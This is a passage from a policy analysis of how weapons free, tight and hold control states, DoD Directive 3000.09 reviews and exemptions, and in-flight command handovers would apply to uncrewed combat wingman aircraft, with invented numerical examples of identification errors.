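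Thibeau's essay *Machines Under Command* comes closest to proposing a set of control states for wingmen. The American Mind published it, and The Blaze reprinted it on 28 June 2026 as *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*. Thibeau wants doctrine to place autonomous weapons under weapons free, tight or hold, with the responsible commander setting the state. The harder it is to tell targets from bystanders, the stricter the state would have to be. He considers weapons free or tight defensible against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict. In downtown Tehran, he would require weapons hold, with a person authorizing each engagement.

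Neither example involves air combat, and the two settings may be harder to rank in the air than on the surface. A wartime strait could be almost empty of merchant ships while the sky above it is full of friendly jets returning with damaged equipment. Thibeau's account of Tehran also leaves out self-defense, although his definition of weapons hold includes it.

### What the definitions would allow

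The table is an inference from applying the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 definitions to a wingman. It assumes that the rules of engagement permit the shot and that the wingman holds engagement authority. It leaves out self-defense.

| Control state | Track labeled friendly | Track labeled unknown | Track labeled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | May not fire | May not fire | May fire |
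| Weapons hold | May not fire | May fire only if ordered | May fire only if ordered |

The meaning of each control state depends heavily on who is assumed to have engagement authority. The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. While that promise holds, "may fire" means that the pilot may order the shot, and the control state limits the pilot's orders rather than giving the wingman its own permission.

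Software could still use the state as a check on those orders. If a pilot under weapons tight told the wingman to attack an unknown track, the aircraft could display a warning and ask for confirmation. This would catch accidental orders and leave the decision to the pilot. The aircraft probably should not refuse outright, because a proper higher authority can order an engagement under any control state, and the wingman might be working from an outdated state or label.

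Weapons free would need more careful programming than its short definition suggests. A pilot who hears "weapons free" knows not to shoot at an airliner labeled neutral. A program that checks only for the label "friendly" would treat the airliner as a target unless its code included the exception from the rules of engagement. The same applies to a third country's fighters, which may fly near a battle without taking part.

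### Who declares a track hostile

Under weapons tight, how freely a wingman can fire depends on who or what can label a track hostile. This could be the flight lead, an air battle manager or the wingman's own software. An air battle manager is an officer who monitors the airspace from a control center or a radar aircraft and directs the fighters in it.

If only the flight lead can declare a track hostile, weapons tight comes close to requiring a separate order for each attack. But a pilot may call a track hostile just to warn others, and under weapons tight that label would also permit the wingman to shoot. Suppose the lead labels a distant bomber hostile but wants to deal with its escorts before revealing the formation. A wingman with engagement authority could attack the bomber at once. Hurley avoids this problem by treating the hostile declaration and the clearance to fire as separate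 decisions, both reserved for people.

The flight lead may also be the busiest person available. Fighter pilots already interpret several displays, follow several radio channels and coordinate other aircraft while flying their own. Hurley recommends giving machines the repetitive and data-heavy part of this work. However, he expects the operator's burden to grow as software does more to find and identify targets, because the operator remains responsible for the result and must understand how the machine reached it.

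An air battle manager usually has a wider view than a pilot. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares control of wingmen by pilots with control by command centers. It favors pilots when a mission needs quick adjustments and command centers when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. The study covers who directs the wingmen, but a similar tradeoff applies to who identifies their targets. For example, the manager may know that a friendly transport has left its route, while the pilot may be close enough to see the aircraft.

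The flight lead cannot always make the declaration. In one of the study's scenarios, F-35s and their wingmen are searching for enemy aircraft when the command center learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command center sends the wingmen to protect it while the F-35s continue their search. The pilots are then too far away to identify aircraft for the wingmen with the F-35s' sensors. Under weapons tight, the declarations would have to come from an air battle manager, another pilot or the wingmen's software.

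To use a manager's declaration, the wingman has to match the track the manager labeled to an object on its own radar. If an enemy jet is chasing a friendly one, the wingman could apply a correct declaration to the wrong jet. The confirmation that Hurley suggests after a lost track would help here too, provided the operator has better information than the wingman.

Onboard software could make the declaration immediately, even without a link to anyone. But then weapons tight would be only as strict as the software's criteria, as it is when an Aegis doctrine statement labels tracks. A commander who ordered weapons tight without knowing those criteria would not know what the order allowed. Hurley argues for keeping this decision with people because machine learning systems have difficulty inferring an enemy's intentions and are unreliable outside their training data, and because a wingman's sensor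 generally observes a target from only one position.

He also wants wingmen to report their confidence in an identification, along with the sensor's type and position and the time of the observation. A pilot could then see that a "hostile" label came from one brief radar contact and ask for a second look. Confidence figures are less helpful when the software processes data from an unfamiliar object, because it may report high confidence in a wrong identification.

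A compromise would let the software withdraw a hostile label but never apply one. If a person had declared an aircraft hostile and the approaching wingman then identified it as a transport, the wingman would halt its attack and request a human decision. This goes beyond Hurley's proposal but fits his division of work. An enemy might imitate a friendly signal to delay an attack, so the pilot would need a way to overrule the software.

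### An invented example

Suppose 100 aircraft, 20 hostile and 80 friendly, come within range of a group of wingmen, whose software labels each of the 100. All the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such encounters.

| Actual identity | Declared hostile | Left unknown | Called friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 14 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Friendly | 0.2 | 1.4 | 78.4 | 80 |

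If the wingmen engage every track the state allows, they attack 14 hostile aircraft and 0.2 friendly ones under weapons tight. Under weapons free they also attack the unknown tracks, which brings the totals to 19.8 hostile and 1.6 friendly. The friendly share of engagements rises from 1.4 percent to 7.5 percent.

The additional engagements under weapons free are riskier than the average for that state. Changing from tight to free adds 7.2 engagements, and 1.4 of them, or nearly one in five, are against friendly aircraft. A commander deciding whether to loosen the state should consider that rate, because the other 14.2 engagements would happen under weapons tight anyway.

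But weapons tight leaves 5.8 more hostile aircraft free to attack. Weapons free would lose fewer friendly aircraft overall if each of those hostile aircraft would otherwise destroy more than about 0.24 friendly aircraft (1.4 divided by 5.8), assuming that every engagement destroys its target and nobody else stops the attackers. If fighters or missile batteries would probably catch the unidentified attackers later, weapons tight would be the better choice.

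The result also depends on how many aircraft are hostile. If the software were just as accurate but only two of the 100 aircraft were hostile, wingmen under weapons free would attack about two hostile and two friendly aircraft, so half of their engagements would be mistakes. Under weapons tight, they would attack 1.4 hostile aircraft and about 0.25 friendly ones. This supports Thibeau's idea that the surroundings should limit the state a commander may choose, but the number of hostile aircraft matters as well as the difficulty of identification, because each aircraft is equally easy to identify however many are hostile.

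With the original numbers, a pilot would probably do more good by resolving unknown tracks than by confirming hostile declarations. About 70 declarations would be right for each wrong one, so a pilot who had to confirm them all might start approving them without much thought, as Patriot crews did. Examining all 14.2 declarations could prevent at most 0.2 attacks on friendly aircraft. Resolving the 7.2 unknown tracks could permit attacks on up to 5.8 more hostile aircraft under weapons tight without endangering any more friendly ones.

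Confirmation is still useful, because real software could be much less accurate than in this example and its mistakes might not be independent. If four wingmen run the same software, one misleading radar return could cause all four to label the same friendly jet hostile. The flight lead would see their agreement as confirmation, although the other three reports would add little to the first. Published accounts of the tests give no error rates for a wingman's software, so nobody outside the program can tell how close the invented numbers are to the real ones.

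### Self-defense under weapons hold

The self-defense exception could give a wingman under weapons hold more freedom than a commander expects. Because no unit commander is aboard to invoke the exception, somebody must decide beforehand whether the wingman may invoke it on its own.

The first case is a wingman that would fire only to save itself. The aircraft is worth protecting because losing it would cost money and might leave the flight lead with fewer missiles and sensors, but no crew would die. Hurley argues that uncrewed aircraft can accept high or even extreme tactical risk because they are expendable, as long as the mission is not in danger. He does not apply this to self-defense, but it weakens the case for letting a wingman kill people to save itself. The wingman might mistakenly shoot down a crewed friendly jet to protect an uncrewed one.

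The wingman could also defend itself without shooting, by turning away, releasing decoys or leaving the area. Jamming an enemy radar is less straightforward. According to DefenseScoop, Jobe told reporters that a person might also have to approve some electronic or cyber effects, because they could be as harmful as a missile "if things go wrong".

A broad right of self-defense could also undermine a weapons hold order. A commander who wanted to attack despite the order could send a wingman close to enemy fighters, wait for them to threaten it and let it fire in self-defense. Commanders can provoke a fight with crewed aircraft in the same way, but the danger to the pilot discourages them, and that restraint is much weaker when no one is on board.

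Firing to save the flight lead is easier to justify, because a human life is at stake. Planners could allow or forbid it in the special instructions for each operation. The wingman would rarely need this permission when the link is working and the pilot has time, because the pilot can order the shot in self-defense. The wingman then serves as the additional weapons bay that Jobe described.

The difficult case is a pilot who cannot respond. Suppose an enemy jet launches a missile from 20 kilometers away and the missile averages one kilometer per second. The pilot has 20 seconds and will spend most of them trying to escape. The wingman could fire at the enemy jet without an order, but that might not save the pilot, because its missile would also need time to arrive and the enemy's missile might continue even if the jet were destroyed. The shot would be more likely to prevent a second launch,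 but the pilot might have time to order a shot for that purpose. These limits weaken the case for letting the wingman fire independently, though the case is stronger if the enemy's missile depends on guidance from the launching aircraft.

What a wingman may do also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Software could plausibly detect a hostile act such as a missile launch. Hostile intent, which also justifies self-defense, is harder to judge because a fast approach or a radar lock may come from a friendly unit that has made a mistake. A wingman that treated every radar lock as an attack could, without violating weapons hold, fire at a friendly battery as an F-16 pilot did in 2003.

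Hurley recommends that the system require a person to confirm a hostile act or hostile intent before a wingman releases a weapon. He makes no exception for self-defense. If planners adopted this rule, a wingman under weapons hold could evade and warn the pilot, but it could not fire by itself. Planners who found that too strict could allow one exception, letting the wingman fire on an aircraft it had detected launching a missile at the flight lead. The software would still have to match the launch to the right aircraft in a crowded fight.

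### Arguments over reusing the states

The main practical argument for reusing the three states is that pilots, controllers and missile crews already know them. A commander can radio the same two-word order to every unit in a sector. If wingmen had their own vocabulary, the commander would have to issue a second order and make sure it agreed with the first. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) argues that wingmen's effectiveness in combat will depend mainly on how well they team with humans, which is a reason to prefer words the humans already use. Hurley quotes AI ethics researchers Peggy Wu and colleagues, who similarly want the control of robots to fit into existing military frameworks.

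Thibeau also makes an argument about responsibility in The American Mind, where he describes a control state as "a decision with a name and an owner". If a wingman under weapons free shot down a friendly jet, investigators could ask who had set the state and why. Without such a rule, he expects engineers and operators to improvise the hardest decisions. The argument is persuasive for the commander's own choice. It helps less if the commander sensibly chose weapons tight and the software then declared a friendly aircraft hostile, because the person who set the state is not the one who wrote or approved the software's criteria.

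The main objection is that the states assume a human will judge a target's identity. Thibeau replies that the public already trusts commanders to set the same states for people, so an objection to trusting them with machines "proves too much". But a commander who orders weapons tight also relies on crews to notice when something is odd, work out what the commander would want and hold their fire. Hurley thinks the present system works because people can interpret intent and implied tasks, and he does not think machines can. One can therefore trust the commander completely and still doubt that an uncrewed wingman under "weapons tight" will behave as a crewed fighter would.

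Supporters could answer that engineers can write down much of what crews understand. *Compliance by Design I*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war institute, describes turning legal obligations into technical safeguards, such as geofencing, which confines a system to a defined area, and logic for distinguishing targets. Engineers could build these safeguards into the software as limits that no commander could loosen, and the control states would operate within them.

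This works best for rules that engineers can express as measurements, such as whether an aircraft has crossed a border. It is harder to apply to judging whether an enemy jet flying toward a friendly base means to attack, defect or surrender. Deveraux cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that distinguishing legitimate targets depends on context, often political context. Deveraux responds that software may learn some of these nuances and that militaries can meanwhile restrict the types of target. For a wingman, commanders might start with enemy drones and cruise missiles, which carry no crew. Misidentification would remain a risk, because a crewed friendly jet can look like a cruise missile, as one did to the crew of USS Gettysburg.

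The word "tight" does not convey some details in Deveraux's checklist, such as the permitted types of target and the time allowed without human contact, so some critics might find three states too crude for an autonomous aircraft. Commanders already attach an area, a period and a type of target to a control state, which answers part of this objection. They do not usually attach a limit on how long a unit may operate without contact, and a wingman's order would probably need one.

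The record of the control states is also disputed. Thibeau calls the existing system "validated" by decades of use, while Bode and Watts argue that air defense systems have set "problematic precedents" for regulating autonomous weapons. The Aegis and Patriot accidents partly support Bode and Watts, because crews could follow a reasonable order and still fire at a friendly aircraft. But those accidents came mostly from wrong identifications, missing information and poor training, which new names for the states would not have corrected. They are therefore a better argument for restricting who or what may declare a track hostile than for inventing new terms.

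A more immediate danger is that people and machines will apply the same order differently. Under "weapons tight", a pilot might want to look at an aircraft before shooting, while an uncrewed wingman might fire as soon as the aircraft is labeled hostile. Commanders could reduce this danger without new terms, because doctrine already lets them set different states for different weapons. They could put crewed fighters under weapons tight and wingmen under weapons hold, and authorize the flight lead to order individual shots. The wingmen would then wait for the pilot's order to fire, as the Air Force has promised, and commanders could loosen the wingmen's state separately if the software proved reliable.

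## What US policy requires before a wingman may fire under a standing permission

The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a wingman's weapons, which is stricter than Pentagon policy requires. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. A wingman that could fire on any hostile track under weapons tight would usually need both approvals.

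### Which edition is in force

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews.

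The 90 days ended on 3 September. There appears to be no public report of a new edition, but the Pentagon may have met the deadline without announcing it. It revised its targeting manual in April 2026 without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is therefore the latest edition whose wording is known, and any newer edition may have changed some of its rules.

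It is also unclear how much an update would change. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in Trump's memorandum. But a week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would limit the danger if the Pentagon shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. In July, Tan (2026) called for updated definitions rather than entirely new ones in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

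### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, and choose when to fire. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system that doesn't need a person's approval before an engagement but is designed to let a person stop one before it does unacceptable damage.

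A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a "specific target group", but a type of aircraft does not. A pilot therefore selects a group by ordering a wingman to attack the four jets now approaching from the north, but not by ordering it to attack any enemy jet of a certain model.

These definitions also put the two readings of the Air Force's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" in different categories. The wingman is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks the track and leaves only the timing to the machine, but it is usually an autonomous weapon if the pilot permits attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area.

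The table applies the definitions to the three control states. It is an inference, because the directive does not mention control states.

| Control state | What the wingman may attack | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | A track the pilot has picked | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Weapons free | Any track not identified as friendly | Software | Autonomous |
| Weapons tight | A hostile track the pilot has picked | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
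| Weapons tight | Any track a person has declared hostile | Unclear | Depends on the purpose of the declaration |
| Weapons tight | Any track its own software has declared hostile | Software | Autonomous |
| Weapons hold | Only a track it is ordered to attack | Pilot or higher authority | Semi-autonomous |
| Weapons hold | Also any track it judges to be attacking it | Software | Autonomous |

The category depends on more than the control state. Even under weapons hold, a wingman can be an autonomous weapon if it may defend itself without asking permission. Any of the autonomous arrangements would be operator-supervised if the pilot could see what the wingman was about to do and stop it in time. If the wingman launches two seconds after choosing a target, the pilot may never have time to use a stop button.

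It is unclear whether a wingman under weapons tight is semi-autonomous when a human declares the target hostile. The Department defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". If the flight lead declares a track hostile knowing that the wingman will attack it, the declaration is effectively a selection. But an air battle manager who labels the track to warn everyone in the sector has identified an enemy without necessarily choosing it for attack. The manager may not count as an "operator" either, because the directive uses that word only for a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The Air Force could keep the wingman semi-autonomous by requiring a separate clearance to fire, as Hurley recommends.

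A label can also come from software on the ground. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat command software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without an operator. The decision to strike may come from the network that directs a drone or missile, though people still tend to look for autonomy in the weapon itself. If such a network automatically declared a track hostile and the wingman attacked it, the wingman's software could accurately record that it had not chosen the target, but no person would have chosen it either. The current definition seems to make this combination autonomous, since only a person can be an operator, but CSIS wants the directive to cover it explicitly.

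### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests and exercises, so the 2026 missile shots did not need the second approval.

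In the first review, the officials check whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for the danger to aircraft or people who are not targets, and keeps engagements within the area and time the commander intends. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the program must have shown that its controls, training and doctrine work, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

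The directive sets no maximum rate of mistakes. It requires "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements while the weapon still accomplishes its mission, and expressly does not require minimizing the risk "by never engaging targets". The officials would therefore have to decide what expected number of hits on friendly aircraft is acceptable, in conditions that might be much more crowded than a test range.

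The review covers what a weapon is designed to do as well as what it is ordered to do. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs approval even if commanders plan to leave the autonomous mode off. So if a wingman was approved only to attack targets an operator had selected, a commander could not let it choose its own by announcing "weapons tight". Combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a particular function, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in this way without specific approval.

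The Air Force is already buying production wingmen. Adding a target-selecting mode to them later would probably count as modifying an existing non-autonomous weapon, which requires both approvals. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can also require a new review. This could conflict with the Air Force's plan to switch quickly between different companies' mission software. A minor update might be covered by the old approval, but a new supplier's method of declaring tracks hostile probably should get a new review.

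Any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver in a case of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the need for the senior approvals, but the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply.

*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The public may therefore not learn whether a wingman has passed a review or received a waiver. Silence about the YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A is poor evidence that either aircraft has or hasn't done so.

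### Exemptions for defense

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts several defensive uses of autonomous weapons, including one that covers uncrewed aircraft. The table shows how these exemptions would probably apply. Aegis and Patriot entered service decades before the directive, so the table does not show how the Pentagon originally approved them.

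| Use | Exempt from senior review? | Relevant exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis fires automatically at missiles attacking its ship | Probably | Defense of platforms with people aboard |
| Patriot fires automatically at missiles attacking an air base | Probably | Static defense of installations with personnel |
| A wingman fires to save itself or another deployed wingman | Probably, if a person supervises | Defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles |
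| A wingman fires to save the flight lead | Possibly | Defense of platforms with people aboard |
| A wingman jams an enemy radar | Probably | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |
| A wingman patrols enemy airspace and attacks any hostile aircraft | No | None |

The exemptions for ships, bases and other crewed platforms cover only "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks and "networked defense", in which the weapon is in a different place from what it protects. A wingman linked to its flight lead might qualify if it shot down a missile heading for the lead. Shooting down the enemy jet that launched the missile is harder to describe as intercepting an attack.

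The exemption for deployed uncrewed vehicles requires operator supervision but omits the words "local", "time-critical" and "saturation". Read literally, it gives a wingman more freedom to defend another wingman than to defend a pilot. The Pentagon may not have intended this, since no one dies when an uncrewed aircraft is lost.

The exempt autonomous weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, and all except those that use jamming or similar effects must be operator-supervised. An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but the directive doesn't specify how to treat a crewed fighter, which is equipment with a person inside. A cautious lawyer might limit a wingman's self-defense under the exemption to missiles and uncrewed aircraft.

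A patrol over a friendly air base is a borderline case for the exemption for installations. If supervised wingmen could fire only at cruise missiles attacking the base, the exemption might cover them, because the defending weapon need not be on the base itself. If the same aircraft then crossed into enemy territory under the same "weapons tight" order, the exemption would no longer apply, even if their software were unchanged, because they would be looking for targets instead of defending a place.

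A wingman program that is exempt from senior review must still go through normal approval, testing and legal review. The exemption does not authorize the wingman to fire, and the rules of engagement and the special instructions on self-defense still apply to every flight.

### What the directive requires when communications fail

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications. Its closest requirement is that a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

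A wingman without a link would not have the second option, so it would have to end any attack that it could not keep within those limits. But the sentence does not require the wingman to stop merely because the link has failed. A semi-autonomous wingman could apparently finish an attack on a target the pilot had already selected, but it could not choose another. An autonomous wingman could continue selecting targets if its approval and its orders allowed it.

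The exemptions for supervised weapons are harder to use without a radio link. A supervised weapon must let people end engagements even when the system fails, and the directive lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. If a pilot can stop the wingman only by radio and the enemy jams the radio, the pilot is no longer supervising it. An aircraft designed to keep defending itself after losing the link would probably need the senior review, despite the exemption for uncrewed vehicles.

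### Whether a standing order is enough human judgment

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. People disagree about whether a commander exercises that judgment by setting a control state, or whether somebody must exercise it again for each attack.

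The directive's wording supports the view that an informed order can be enough. It calls for judgment by "commanders and operators" and does not mention individual attacks. In the first senior review, reviewers check for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes", which suggests that decisions made before takeoff count. The directive also allows approval of weapons that select targets without further intervention, which would make little sense if a person had to judge every target separately.

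Supporters usually have in mind a more detailed order than "weapons tight", with limits on area, time and targets like those Deveraux proposes. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, retired general David Petraeus and a co-author also expect commanders to program the conditions for aborting an attack. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that the commander remains responsible for the whole mission, and that commanders will accept this because their forces cannot survive on a modern battlefield without autonomous systems.

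The best reply is that a commander can accept responsibility for an attack without judging it. A commander who sets weapons tight at 0200 cannot know that a damaged friendly jet will cross the area at 0340. If the commander also does not know the software's criteria, he or she has not really judged which aircraft the wingman should attack.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Those who want a human decision for each attack can cite such public statements, but they describe current practice, and the directive allows more. The revised targeting manual describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and it acknowledges that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual also calls for clear ethical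 guidelines but does not supply them.

The argument for judging each attack separately is that the relevant facts often emerge only at the last moment. A person can look at a strange track and remember that a transport is overdue. But requiring approval does not guarantee that the person giving it thinks about the decision. The captain of USS Gettysburg decided himself to fire, and Patriot crews have had as little as a minute to decide. A rested staff that spends an afternoon choosing a narrow area and checking the flight schedule may exercise more judgment than a pilot who presses "approve" while evading a missile.

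How much judgment a commander exercises in giving an order depends largely on the order's scope. Suppose a commander gives a wingman a "weapons tight" order, and one aircraft enters the wingman's area every five minutes. If the order lasts ten minutes, it covers about two aircraft, and the commander may know from the schedule which ones to expect. If the same order lasts six hours, it covers 72, and the commander can know very little about most of them.

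Under the 2023 text, setting a control state can plausibly count as appropriate human judgment if the commander understands the software's criteria, limits the area and time, and has good information about friendly aircraft. Without those conditions, the argument that it counts is weak, even if the order is formally lawful. Allies may set different requirements. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so two countries' wingmen could receive the same control state but need different amounts of human involvement.

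### Proposals to certify target-selecting weapons

Congress may make some of these conditions law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would codify the senior review and set criteria for testing. According to Liang, covered systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene in or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. After a friendly fire accident, investigators could use these records to tell whether a person or the software had declared the track hostile.

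The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Public accounts of Patriot in Iraq lack a count of the mistakes that operators caught in time. The repository could provide that count for wingmen, although the public might not see it. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against a realistic enemy, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill's passage through Congress was uncertain, and the House version left more decisions to the Pentagon.

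A single certificate for the whole wingman could hide important differences between its functions. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends specifying which functions of a system are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. One certificate might cover flying and tracking, another attacking targets the pilot has selected, and a third selecting cruise missiles as targets over a defended base. Commanders would then know which permissions they could safely combine with each control state.

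After a weapon's initial operational testing, the existing directive requires tailored tests of each new or revised "operating state" when the Pentagon's test director orders them. If engineers built weapons free, tight and hold into a wingman's software, each would plausibly count as an operating state. Under the directive, changing how a system can move between states may also require testing the whole system again. A software update that let a new person, or the wingman itself, switch from hold to tight could therefore need as much testing as a new way of choosing targets.

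## Changing a wingman's state in flight

A flight lead might want a wingman under weapons tight near a friendly base, weapons free over enemy territory and weapons hold on the way home. If only a person may release a weapon, the lead can deal with a delayed change by not ordering a shot. But a wingman with standing permission to fire would act on the old state until the new one reached its software. The US military does not appear to have published a procedure for this change, so any account of how it should work has to combine existing air defense practice with ideas about controlling uncrewed aircraft.

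### Who should set the state

The area air defense commander holds authority over control states, and the U.S. Air Force allows it to be delegated down to the tactical level. The area commander knows the plan for the whole force, including when strike aircraft will return and which batteries lie along their route. But one commander cannot follow every small fight in a theater. CSIS quotes a 1986 Army field manual's warning that too much centralization "slows action and leads to inertia". The area commander is therefore better placed to set the loosest state allowed for wingmen in each area than to change an individual aircraft's state.

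An air battle manager can react faster and still sees a whole sector. CSIS favors this kind of control for defending friendly airspace, where aircraft share the work with ships and missile batteries. A manager could put every wingman in the sector under weapons hold with one order, even if the wingmen were flying with different leads. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter Drones Could Be Commanded By U.S. Pilots* that Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force have controlled an MQ-28 from an E-7A radar aircraft. However, a manager far from the fight depends on a longer link than the flight lead does and may not know what the lead has just seen.

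When a fight changes quickly, the flight lead is the best candidate to change a wingman's control state. In one of CSIS's scenarios, two F-35s with four wingmen each meet more enemy aircraft than they expected. The lead orders the wingmen to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pull back. CSIS expects pilots to choose such tasks from profiles that planners prepared before the flight. Each profile could include a control state, so that one command would change both the task and the permission to fire. This would save time, but a pilot thinking only about the task might switch to a less restrictive state without noticing. The cockpit display would have to show the new state before the pilot confirmed the command.

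The wingman's own software could change the state fastest, and without a link. But the software should not be able to loosen the state, because an error that made it identify too many contacts as enemies could then also widen its permission to shoot at them. Tightening is less dangerous, so the software could reasonably switch to weapons hold when a sensor fails or the aircraft leaves its assigned area.

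The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCTP 3-20C*, a manual on defending against air attack, bases the degree of control over weapons on the rules of engagement, the quality of the air picture and the ability to communicate with the weapons. This guidance concerns how closely a headquarters supervises firing, but the same factors affect who should set a wingman's state. An air battle manager with a clear picture and good links could set it during a defensive patrol, and the flight lead could take over when the formation flew beyond the manager's radar coverage.

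Several people could share the authority if the wingman always obeyed the strictest order in force. Suppose the area commander permits weapons free, the air battle manager orders weapons tight, and the flight lead orders weapons hold. The wingman stays at weapons hold until the lead lifts that order, then changes to weapons tight because the manager's order still applies. This rule is easy to program, and it prevents a pilot from canceling a restriction that somebody else imposed for reasons the pilot may not know.

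### If anyone may tighten but only a named authority may loosen

Existing doctrine has a one-way rule for air defense warnings but apparently not for control states. The case for adopting one for wingmen is that people who notice a mistake are often not in charge. A pilot in another formation may recognize a friendly jet that a wingman is about to attack. If that pilot had to find the wingman's flight lead first, the warning might come too late.

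The drawback of this rule is that wingmen will sometimes stop fighting needlessly. Suppose people and software tighten the state 100 times, and five of these changes each save a friendly aircraft while the other 95 are needless. If 2 percent of needless changes lead to the loss of a friendly aircraft because the wingman fails to stop an attacker, the force saves five aircraft and loses 1.9 on average, so the rule is worth having on these invented numbers.

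The calculation changes if the enemy can cause the tightening, for example by jamming a link, imitating a friendly aircraft's signals or flying close to an airliner. It would do so just before attacking, when a hold does the most harm. If the enemy triggered 20 more changes and half of them led to the loss of a friendly aircraft, the force would lose 11.9 aircraft in total and still save only five.

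Commanders could keep most of the benefit by making these changes narrow and brief. A pilot from another formation might be able to stop a wingman from attacking one track for 30 seconds, but not to put every wingman in the sector under weapons hold. The restriction would then end unless the flight lead or the air battle manager confirmed it. The wingman would also report who or what caused the change, so the lead could recognize a pattern of false alarms.

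When a restriction ends automatically, the wingman's state loosens, but only back to a level that the named authority has already approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include "conditions for automatic permissions" among the things air defense planners should establish, so the idea that a permission can take effect without a new order has some precedent in doctrine.

### Handing a wingman to another flight lead

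When a flight lead runs low on fuel, suffers damage or gets a new mission, its wingmen may have to stay behind. According to Trevithick, the Air Force has a formal agreement with the Navy and the Marine Corps to develop common control architectures for passing wingmen between the services in flight. These would allow a Navy pilot's equipment to command an Air Force wingman, but the services would still have to decide which permissions transfer with the aircraft.

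A handover between leads is most dangerous when each lead thinks the other is in charge, or when both send orders. The acknowledgment procedure that air defense units use for temporary transfers of authority could serve as a model. The outgoing lead would send the new lead the wingman's current state, the time limit on that state, any special restrictions and the targets the wingman was attacking. The new lead would accept the handover, and the wingman would confirm to both leads that it had changed commanders. Until then, the wingman would accept orders to loosen its state only from the outgoing lead, but orders to tighten it from either.

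A handover may also make the old state unsuitable. In CSIS's scenario, wingmen leave a search for enemy fighters to protect a distant support aircraft. Weapons free might have been acceptable in the search area if no friendly aircraft were flying there, but it would be reckless around the support aircraft and its escorts. If the weapons free order covered only the search area, it would stop applying to the wingmen as they left, even if neither commander remembered to cancel it.

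The Joint Chiefs tell planners to designate a primary and a secondary control center for all active air and missile defense forces. Wingmen could similarly carry a short list of successors to the flight lead. If the enemy shot down the lead, the next person on the list would take command, preferably with the wingman at weapons hold until that person accepted.

### Wingmen under allied command

A Boeing official expects US and Australian fighter pilots to be technically able to take turns flying the same MQ-28, according to Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* The legal and military arrangements seem less advanced. In July 2026 General Kevin Schneider, head of the US Air Force in the Pacific, said American and Australian operators could start to look at "command and control architectures, authorities" as the program develops. An MQ-28 flew with an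 American F-15EX at the Valiant Shield exercise that year, but Trevithick could not establish whether any crewed aircraft gave it direct commands.

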